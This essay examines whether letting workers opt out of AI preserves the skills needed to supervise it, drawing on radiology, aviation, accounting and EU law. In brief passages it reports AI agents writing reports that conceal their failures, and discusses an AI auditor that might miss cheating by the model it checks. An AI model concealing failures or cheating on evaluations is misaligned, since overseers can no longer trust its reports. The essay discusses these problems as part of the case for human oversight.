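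Suppose she succeeds half the time by herself and 80 percent of the time with AI. A successful short project is worth 1 to her, and a successful long one is worth 2 after allowing for the delay. Resisting temptation subtracts the square of the immediate reward she gives up. Before AI is available, doing the long project herself is worth (0.5 × 2) − 0.5², or 0.75. With AI, the immediate reward she gives up rises to 0.8, so the same unaided work is worth only 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

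The engineer has not used the AI, but having it available makes unaided work less attractive to her. She may respond by switching to a short project, or by letting the AI do the work and giving up the chance to learn. This could explain why so many chess students wanted no tips at all. An opt-in rule lets her refuse AI, but she may have to resist using it with every calculation.

Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI can have the opposite effect and lead some people to learn. In their model, these people would never build the skill without AI, because becoming skilled also brings more temptation to take quick rewards. AI can change their decision by changing how attractive it is to remain unskilled.

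### People who protect skills they value

Some people do practise deliberately, which is the best reply to this evidence. One cancer specialist made a treatment plan without AI every week, and an Anthropic engineer sometimes did tasks by hand that Claude could have done. Professionals may care more about such skills than volunteers care about fractions. Caosun and Aral point out that a software engineer in a city with many employers has good reason to stay skilled, because her ability helps her find another job.

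Chess shows that people can keep a skill that machines also have. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites evidence that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to think for themselves, and they knew they could not use a computer in a contest. Most office workers do not have to prepare for a similar event where AI is banned.

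Motivation helps, but it may not be enough. In the chess experiment, the button hurt learning less among students who had already spent more hours a week on chess, but even the most motivated learned less than similar students without it. Stronger players relied on the button too much, just as beginners did, so being good at something does not guarantee that a person will protect the skill.

In Caosun and Aral's model, free choice could still affect experts and beginners very differently. When AI helps beginners more than experts, beginners use it more, lose skill and then have even more reason to use it. Experts gain less from it and keep practising. In one calculation, where the highest possible skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end up with no skill, while those who start above it reach 5. Real workers are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the chess results are evidence against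 such a split. But if the model is even partly right, an opt-in rule will work best for people who learned their job before AI arrived and worst for the beginners who will eventually replace them.

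## What skill AI supervision needs and who will have it

Suppose the engineer does enough unaided work to keep her skill. The people who use her buildings benefit only if that skill helps her catch the AI system's mistakes and her firm chooses her to check the system's work. These two conditions are the last two premises of the argument from free choice.

### The parts of a supervisor's job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. For the engineer, this means noticing that a calculation looks wrong, working out why, deciding whether to act, and then redoing the work or stopping the system. Being able to calculate without AI matters more for some of these tasks than for others.

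| Part of the job | Example | Ability to do the work unaided | Knowledge of how the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | A beam looks too thin for its span | Essential, unless a simple test reveals the error | Useful for choosing where to look |
| Diagnosing it | The system left out the weight of snow on the roof | Essential | Very useful |
| Deciding to intervene | She holds back the drawings two days before a deadline | Useful for judging the danger | Useful for judging whether other drawings have the same fault |
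| Redoing the work | She recalculates the frame herself | Essential | Of little use |
| Stopping the system | She blocks it from issuing more drawings | Of little use | Useful |

An engineer who has sized hundreds of beams may see that one is too thin before she knows why. To find the reason, she has to know which loads belong in the calculation. Some people can notice a problem but not diagnose it. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, every pilot remarked on the faulty altimeter, but almost a third did not check the other altimeters.

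Knowing how AI fails is a separate kind of expertise. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI agents that try to use tools that don't exist, use real ones with the wrong settings, or write reports that conceal their failures. A human colleague might forget a check, but she would seldom make up a record of having done it. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents have developed some risky shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes automated tests.

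An engineer who never used AI would stay good at calculating but learn little about how the system goes wrong. To supervise it well, she needs to work regularly both with and without it. An opt-in rule guarantees neither, which weakens the argument from free choice.

A skilled supervisor may also fail to act on her doubts. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Two said they would feel compelled to order further tests if the AI marked an aneurysm, even if they doubted it was there, because of the possible legal consequences. A right to override the AI might protect them from their employer, but not necessarily from a lawsuit. Gaube and colleagues also point out that a supervisor needs enough information. If the engineer's software shows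 only the final beam sizes and hides the loads it assumed, even an expert may miss the omission.

One person does not have to do all of this. A technician could stop the system, and a specialist could diagnose faults that others report. But whoever looks at the output first has to notice that something is wrong, or nobody will call the specialist.

### Whether experts catch more AI errors

The clearest evidence comes from radiology, where researchers have given the same wrong suggestions to doctors with different amounts of experience. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 sets of mammograms. The suggestions, supposedly from an AI, were right for the first ten sets, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

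In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on written descriptions of breast cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either roughly right or badly wrong. Half of the trainees were in their first three years. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement.

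Kim and colleagues used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the system, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the system had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm.

| Study and measure | Experience | AI right or absent | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly | Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
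| | Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct advice on what to do next | Early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: harmless features rated as certainly not aneurysms | Little | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Great | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In all three studies, wrong suggestions misled the most experienced group least. The difference matters most when a patient has cancer. In the trainee study, a falsely reassuring estimate on malignant cases cut the early trainees' accuracy from 92 to 48 percent, while the advanced trainees did no worse than usual.

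The aneurysm results also suggest that experts' advantage goes beyond spotting abnormal vessels. Without AI, the least experienced radiologists were just as likely as the most experienced to rate the harmless features as certainly normal, but they abandoned this right answer when the AI disagreed. The early trainees in the breast study also often followed the wrong estimates, even though they had less confidence in them than in the right ones. Practice may therefore help a supervisor partly by giving her good reasons to trust her own judgement.

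These experiments were small, with only three radiologists at each level in the aneurysm study and ten trainees in each group in the breast study. A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms. But that comparison included all errors, so the more experienced radiologists may still have been better at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions.

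Expertise alone is not enough. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems a poor substitute for knowing which mistakes to expect.

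Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. When an AI system failed to flag a cancer, the share of cancers that a typical radiologist found dropped from 71 to 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed. A supervisor can examine a false alarm, but nothing on a drawing shows that the snow load was left out.

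Experts miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts detected 29 percent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

Experts may also reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than beginners to ignore the AI when it was right, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. This did not hurt the experts in the aneurysm study, who found about as many real aneurysms with the AI as without it. The AI helped the least experienced radiologists far more, raising their detection of real aneurysms from 69 to 100 percent, but it also made them more likely to report false ones.

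This evidence supports the premise that skill helps people catch AI errors, but it compares experts with beginners. The engineer needs to know whether an expert who keeps practising catches more errors than an equally experienced expert who has stopped, and no known experiment tests this. In the nearest result, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who had learned a library with AI did worst at finding faults in code that used the library, but these programmers were also beginners.

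A supervisor's skill will also protect her only in the areas she practises. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely on AI too much when a task lies slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. An engineer who calculates steel frames by hand every week may be little better than a beginner at checking an AI's designs for timber roofs.

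### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to competent people.

These duties cover most of the supervisor's job, including knowing how the AI fails, but Article 14 does not expressly require her to be able to do the work herself. The "competence" in Article 26 could include that ability, but an employer might argue that a course on the software is enough. The World Economic Forum article on oversight argues that the Act can guarantee a person the chance to intervene, but not that she can still tell when she should.

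Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. This resembles a right to refuse AI, but the aim is to prevent harm in that situation. An engineer could hardly use this provision to justify working without AI every Friday to stay in practice.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand, without changing their content. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the delay final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new deadline is December 2, 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including hiring and education, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The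 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. Employers could use that time to find out whether their supervisors can still do the work, though the postponement does not require them to.

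Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The World Economic Forum article explains that regulators expect a human reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, so a token review is not enough. This helps someone whose loan application an AI system rejects, but it does not apply to sizing a beam. The engineer's software would probably also fall outside the AI Act's eight listed areas, so her firm's choice of supervisor would depend mostly on professional rules and its own judgement.

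### Who becomes the supervisor

Suppose one worker in five declines AI and keeps the skill needed to check it. If a large firm picks five supervisors at random, the chance that none of them declined AI is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Firms rarely promote people at random, and promoting by output would leave even fewer supervisors who had declined AI. If one in five workers declined AI and they were half as likely as AI users to be promoted, they would make up only one in nine of the people promoted. The chance that all five supervisors were AI users would then be (8/9)⁵, or about 55 percent. A firm like Accenture, which ties promotion to regular AI use, might exclude workers who decline AI almost entirely. But a firm that chose supervisors for their unaided performance could fill all five posts with skilled people even if few workers declined AI.

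Having one skilled supervisor out of five may not help much either. If each checks an equal share of the AI system's work, four-fifths of it goes to people who may not spot the system's mistakes. They could send doubtful cases to the skilled supervisor, but they would first have to recognise them.

An accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call AccComp relied on one expert in this way. Their 2023 study of AccComp and their 2018 paper on fixed-asset software probably concern the same company, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The 2023 study, based on 25 interviews, gives a much fuller account of who kept the skill.

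When AccComp introduced the software in 2008, it appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and passed on the lessons to the team. The company encouraged the others to attend too but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. The accountants were legally responsible for their clients' tax reports, yet they sent the software's reports to the tax office without examining them.

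AccComp withdrew the software in 2015 because managers wanted a single accounting system. The key user was unhappy with the decision and left soon after, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about figures that did not match. AccComp had to call in consultants from the company that made the old software to trace the errors and correct the reports.

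The director of the firm's accounting centre was still highly proficient in fixed assets, and she was surprised that accountants could explain a figure only by saying it came from the software's report. "That is completely against my principles," she said. But her skill did not protect the clients, because the accountants who had to check the reports did not have it.

AccComp made training compulsory, held workshops on example cases and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The loss was therefore reversible, but recovery was slow and depended on outside experts who still understood the work.

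An opt-in rule would probably not have prevented any of this, because the accountants were delighted with the software and would have chosen it anyway. The software was also so reliable that they had little reason to check it. The evidence comes from interviews at a single firm, where people had to remember how they had worked years earlier.

### Where future supervisors come from

When today's supervisors retire, their replacements will need to have learned the work. Junior engineers have traditionally learned by doing simple calculations that a senior colleague checks. An opt-in rule lets a junior refuse to use AI for a calculation, but it does not oblige the firm to give her any calculations. The firm could have its senior engineers do the routine work with AI and hire fewer juniors.

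AI can tempt firms to train fewer junior staff by lowering the value of the work they do while learning. Suppose a junior engineer costs a firm $60,000 a year in pay and $20,000 in senior colleagues' time, and her routine calculations are worth $85,000. The firm gains $5,000 a year while she learns. If AI can do the same calculations so cheaply that hers are worth only $30,000, the firm loses $50,000 a year while training her.

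The firm might still pay this if it were sure of having a skilled supervisor later. But as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s, employers have little reason to pay for general skills that workers can take elsewhere. A rival that trained nobody could wait until the engineer was fully qualified, then use the money it had saved to offer her a higher salary. Every firm would want skilled supervisors but prefer that another firm train them.

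A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose the engineer's firm has five supervisors. Each needs ten years' experience before promotion and then serves for 20 years, so one retires every four years. The firm stops giving new recruits unaided work today. For the next decade, everyone it promotes will have had some of the old training. In year ten, it promotes the first supervisor who has had none, notices the problem and immediately restores unaided work for new recruits, but those recruits will not be ready to supervise until year 20. If supervisors retire in years 10, 14 and 18, three of the five supervisors in year 20 will never have learned to do the calculations themselves.

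The firm could shorten this delay by retraining its existing staff, as AccComp did, or by using AI to teach beginners faster. Junior work also might not disappear. Margondai and colleagues report that the predicted shift of human work towards specifying tasks and checking results appears in experiments but is barely visible in labour-market data. Still, an individual right to refuse AI does little to help a beginner whose employer no longer needs her to practise.

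### When AI is better than its supervisor

All of this assumes that human skill is worth keeping, which becomes less obvious as AI overtakes the people who supervise it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI systems could choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. People might have expected this kind of judgement to remain human for longer than writing code.

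Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The expert or AI system being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carried them out, which kept programming ability from affecting the results. For each problem, the researchers used the best expert's attempt as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

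A supervisor whose judgement is worse than the system's can do harm by overruling it. Suppose the engineer's system makes mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 calculations. She corrects half of the mistakes but also wrongly changes 2 percent of the 900 good calculations, so she removes 50 errors and adds 18. Now suppose a better system makes only 20 mistakes in every 1,000. With the same skill, she removes 10 errors and adds about 20, which makes the results worse. At these rates, her changes improve the results only if the system makes more than about 38 mistakes in every 1,000 calculations.

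There is some evidence that this happens. Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used older and simpler systems than today's. In the example, all mistakes count equally. If a missed error could bring down a building and a false alarm takes an hour to recheck, the engineer should keep intervening, as long as she rechecks a calculation before changing it.

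One reply to the objection is that checking work can be easier than doing it. The engineer can confirm that the upward forces at a building's supports add up to the weight on them without recalculating every beam, and so could a person with much less skill than the AI. But the forces will balance even if the AI left out the weight of snow, because the total covers only the loads it included. To catch that mistake, the engineer has to know which loads should be there.

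Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose results were quick to check. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Even so, AI may be weakest relative to people where its work is hardest to check. Human skill would be most valuable there, and a simple test could not replace it.

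People must also still set goals and judge whether the results meet them. *TasteVal* does not measure how well AI chooses which problems to solve, and its transcripts show a weakness in how AI judges results. The best experts first measured how much their scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

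That weakness may not last long at the current rate of progress. People may not always be the ones who supply new ideas, either. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly original component, but they also found none among the experts' submissions. Setting goals may also require little of the skill that opt-in rules are supposed to protect. A client can ask for an office block that will stand for 60 years without knowing how to size a beam. She keeps control of the goal but has to trust someone else's judgment on whether the design meets it.

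The remaining reply is that AI can help people check AI. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the record of every attempt and look for cheating, such as training on data that the rules prohibited. They then confirmed each flagged case by hand. This let a few people oversee far more work than they could have read, but confirming the flagged cases would not reveal cheating the auditor had missed.

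The auditor ran on Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, and flagged none of that model's final submissions. Opus 5.5 may not have cheated, but a model that does not recognise a trick as cheating could both use it and overlook it. A different model would make a better auditor, although models that learned from similar data may miss some of the same tricks. If two AI systems rate a beam as safe and a third does not, the engineer cannot rely on the majority and may have to do the calculation herself.

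## Rules that require practice without AI

An opt-in rule lets the engineer practise without AI, but she may never do so. A practice requirement would make her do so, for instance by having her size some beams herself every month. American aviation uses both approaches. Pilots can often choose how much of a flight to fly by hand, but they must also practise and pass tests to keep flying.

### What airline pilots have to do

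The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces three rules related to flying by hand. *Pilot qualification*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings. The FAA's *Proficiency checks* covers the tests pilots must pass, and the eCFR's *Pilots* lists manoeuvres they must practise in a simulator.

| Binding rule | Minimum | What it measures |
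|---|---|---|
| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or a simulator, every 90 days | How many the pilot has made |
| Proficiency checks | For captains, a check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within the past six | Performance on set manoeuvres |
| Simulator training | Slow flight, false airspeed readings, a departure and arrival by hand, and recovery from stalls and other loss of control, every 24 months | Satisfactory completion |

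The recent-experience rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so a pilot could leave it on for most of each approach and still comply. The minimum is also low. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the American minimum. Yet long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. A pilot who falls below the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls this a "routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights.

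Proficiency checks have more force, because an airline may not use a pilot who fails one until she passes.

The FAA recommends hand-flying on ordinary flights but does not require it. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, but to let the captain decide when conditions were suitable. It also warned against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and states that it does not have the force of law.

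The warning about quotas for manual flying also applies to quotas for work without AI. Nobody knows how many hours of unaided work an engineer needs to stay skilled. People might also practice at a bad time to meet the quota, just as a pilot might fly by hand in bad weather at the end of the month.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Its auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the latter allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide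 analysis to confirm this. The FAA had also not checked whether its 2013 advice had led to more hand-flying.

Training and tests had similar gaps. None of the simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of a mistake while being graded. The rules allowed varying levels of automation, so a pilot could pass without showing how well she flew by hand.

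The simulator training in the table became compulsory in 2019, after the audit. The FAA cited that training in its reply, but the auditors objected that the agency had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough. In its later *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, the FAA tried to find out how airlines had applied the 2017 advice.

In its 2022 guidance, the FAA also acknowledges that many compulsory hand-flown exercises are "well-known and repetitive", so they may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control.

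### Ten minutes of manual control

These rules are mainly meant to keep pilots able to take over from automation, but practice may also help people notice when they need to. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel while watching an automated system that dealt with the engines.

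In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back. In another, only people who had monitored the automation poorly took over. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

Every group was bad at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then switched to manual control for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures once the automation was back on. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift.

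The improvement was probably in attention rather than skill, because forty minutes of automation is too short for much skill to fade and ten minutes of practice is too short to rebuild it. Hilburn's *Dynamic decision aiding* describes the evidence that such handovers preserve manual skill as preliminary and notes that it generally comes from control and monitoring tasks. The benefit might be smaller for a lawyer who checks AI-written arguments, since her work doesn't involve monitoring instruments such as engine gauges.

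An employer could copy either version of the experiment by requiring a short period of unaided work each day, either from everyone or only from those who were failing to catch errors. The second version would take less time, but the employer would first have to identify those people.

### Sessions without AI and first judgements

The engineer's firm could schedule sessions without AI. Every other Friday, for example, she might size a building's frame with the system off. This would exercise the whole skill, including deciding which loads to include, if she started from the architect's drawings and not from the AI's draft.

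The chess course offers some support for requiring practice without AI, since rationed help worked better there than help on demand. The Polish doctors are a less encouraging precedent. They regularly had days without AI and their performance still declined, though AI may not have caused the decline.

One session a fortnight may also be too little. In the earlier model of practice and disuse, someone who does a tenth of her work unaided ends up with a skill of 0.18. To keep her skill at 0.7 with the same amount of unaided time, she would need practice that built skill about ten times as fast per hour as ordinary work. Well-chosen exercises might teach her faster than ordinary work does, but ten times as fast is a lot to expect.

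She could turn the sessions into a formality by picking the simplest frame, or by looking at the AI's answer first. The firm could prevent both by choosing the project at random and withholding the AI's answer until she had submitted hers.

On every live project, she could also record her own judgement before the AI's answer appears. She might write down the loads she would include and a rough size for each beam, then open the system's calculation. This preserves the habit of forming her own view and should reduce automation bias. It does less to maintain the skills of a full calculation, which a rough estimate doesn't exercise.

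Breast screening shows how radiologists can practise without AI while patients still benefit from it. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every examination. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which both radiologists read the examinations without seeing the AI's results. The AI then acted as a third reader. If it gave an examination a high enough risk score, radiologists discussed the case together even if neither of the first two had flagged it. This process detected cancer better than the usual two readings. The result doesn't show whether the radiologists kept their skills, but they did a full unaided search each time.

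This arrangement saves no reading time, which is one of the main reasons to buy the software. People can also stop trying if they know the AI's answer is coming. A radiologist, for example, could mark every examination as normal and wait to be corrected. To discourage this, a hospital could compare her first judgements with what the patients turned out to have, and show her the results.

### Tests and planted errors

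A test without AI provides little practice in itself, but it can show that a skill is fading and give people a reason to maintain it. The engineer's firm might test its supervisors twice a year and, like an airline, let only those who pass stay in the job.

Performance in a test can differ greatly from performance at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 past examinations, half of which showed cancer. The table compares their results with the original decisions on the same examinations.

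| Setting | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the test, radiologists found more cancers but raised many more false alarms, probably because cancer was so common that they came to expect it. A supervisor who knows that a test contains errors may likewise catch mistakes that she would miss during ordinary work. Tests also become a formality if they stay the same from year to year, as the FAA warns about its hand-flown exercises. If the tests always leave out the snow load, for example, an engineer could learn to check for it for that reason.

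Her firm could measure how she performs on an ordinary day by altering a few of the AI system's results without telling her which, then recording how many she catches. This would help keep her alert, though it would give her little practice at calculating. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos missed almost half of even the larger planted mistakes, so this method can expose a problem that would go unnoticed in normal output.

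Measuring one person's performance takes many planted errors. If the engineer catches 16 out of 20, her score is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If she catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. But planting too many errors could distort her behaviour, as the abundance of cancers seems to have done in the radiology test, and make her reject good calculations. A firm might do better to plant few errors and combine several supervisors' results, which would show how well its checking worked without ranking individuals.

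The method becomes a formality if the errors are obvious, such as a beam that is far too thin, or if colleagues warn each other. It can also be dangerous, because an error the engineer missed could end up in a real building. The software would therefore have to restore the correct figure before anyone used the drawings.

### Protected training for juniors

Juniors still have to acquire the skill, so they should do some unaided work before they depend on AI. The inspector general's audit describes a training plan that Airbus announced in 2014 for its new A350. The plan devoted the first simulator session to manual flying, so that pilots would learn how the aircraft handled before they learned to use its automation. An engineering firm could similarly have new recruits size beams by hand before giving them access to the AI system.

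Tsim and colleagues propose something similar for medical training. They sort tasks by what the learner knows and what AI can do, and reserve some "non-negotiable" tasks for the learner to do with a human expert instead of AI. Their framework is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it.

Beginners may be bad at deciding which tasks to do without AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who practised on virtual patients. At least 95 percent of them overestimated how well they had done. A student who overestimates her knowledge may give AI a task whose result she cannot check. This is a good reason for teachers to choose some of the tasks students do without AI, and another reason to doubt that an opt-in rule alone would protect beginners.

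Quillen College of Medicine in Tennessee has a five-step process for deciding on access to AI, and the Geisel School of Medicine at Dartmouth has announced a four-year AI curriculum. The Association of American Medical Colleges published guiding principles on AI in 2025. As Tsim and colleagues describe them, these policies deal more with access to AI and teaching about it than with practice without it. They also apply to whole groups of students and do not govern an individual student's decision about whether to open an AI tool.

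Training without AI can easily fail. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of trainee doctors already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, while 97.1 percent had received no formal teaching about it. A hospital that bans AI during an exercise may only drive trainees to use it on their phones. Trainees would find it harder to evade a requirement to explain their reasoning. One trainee in her second year after medical school had an AI-written note that was "flawless" in structure and detail, but she struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

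### What withholding AI can cost

The main objection to requiring unaided practice is that it may harm patients and clients. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones. It also advised the radiologists on what they saw.

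*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-supported reading detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, so AI support did not cause more false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

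These results can be used to estimate how many fewer cancers screening would find during practice without AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. If these were the cancers that screening had missed, they made up 19.5 percent of all cancers with AI and 26.2 percent without it, so screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

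If a programme screened 100,000 women and withheld AI from a tenth of them so that its radiologists could practise, it would find about 14 fewer cancers. Only about two more cancers would appear before the next screening, and the trial could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. Later screening might find many of the other missed cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The programme would also need about 8,800 extra readings. It might struggle to staff them, since ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see staff shortages as a reason to adopt AI.

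Fourteen delayed diagnoses, or even two, would be hard to justify to the women affected. But a radiologist can work without AI while her patients still benefit from it. If the AI acts as a third reader, patients get both her unaided reading and the AI's. She can also practise on past cases, where no patient is waiting for the result.

Past cases also let a radiologist learn immediately whether she was right, and they let a hospital choose cancers that its AI system missed, which are the ones she most needs to catch. The 379 cancers in the reader study are about as many as she would see in 50,000 ordinary examinations. But a set with so many cancers gives her little practice at spotting a rare one among hundreds of normal images. A hospital could mix a few past cases into her normal work so that she practices this too.

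Flight simulators reduce risk in the same way, by letting pilots practise engine failures and stalls that no airline would stage with passengers on board. The engineer could redo the calculations for finished buildings, including some with known design faults, while the AI system continued to do the calculations for current clients.

Practising on past cases can protect clients, but it reduces the employer's output more than practising on live ones. In the earlier example, a worker handles 12 cases a day with AI and 8 without it. If she spends a tenth of her time on live cases without AI, her average falls to 11.6 cases a day, a loss of about 3 percent. If she spends that time on past cases, which produce nothing the firm can sell, it falls to 10.8, a loss of 10 percent. An employer might therefore prefer her to practise on live cases even when past ones would be safer.

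### Combining a right to refuse with a duty to practise

The engineer's firm could keep its opt-in rule and add a minimum amount of practice. Each month, she would have to size a few randomly chosen frames, mostly from finished projects, without AI. AI would remain optional for the rest of her work.

The minimum would protect the skills of people who, like the accountants at AccComp, would happily leave all the work to software. It would limit their freedom a little, because they could not use AI during practice.

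The right to refuse AI would still matter, because the required minimum of practice might be too low. An engineer who felt her judgement slipping could do more of her work unaided, and the firm could not order her to use AI. She would also need a separate target for unaided work, and practice hours would have to count as paid work. If she had to fit them in after meeting a full day's target, she would probably rush them.

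To select skilled supervisors, the firm could test people without AI, including on unfamiliar faults, and allow only those who pass to approve the system's calculations. Neither the right to refuse AI nor the minimum amount of unaided work would make it choose skilled people. Juniors would need to do a larger share of their work unaided than experienced staff, and someone would need to check that work and explain their mistakes.

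The two rules conflict in one respect, because a supervisor needs experience with the AI system but the firm cannot order her to use it under an opt-in rule. The firm could require that experience for the supervising job and let everyone else decline to use AI. But if supervising were the only route to promotion, anyone who wanted to advance would be under pressure to use AI. The firm would then need another senior role for engineers who preferred to work without it.

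The firm would also need better records than the FAA had in 2016. A log of practice hours alone would not show whether the AI was off or whether the work was good, so the firm should record both, along with the results of tests and planted errors. It could then raise the minimum amount of practice if supervisors' unaided scores fell from one year to the next, and try lowering it if they held steady.
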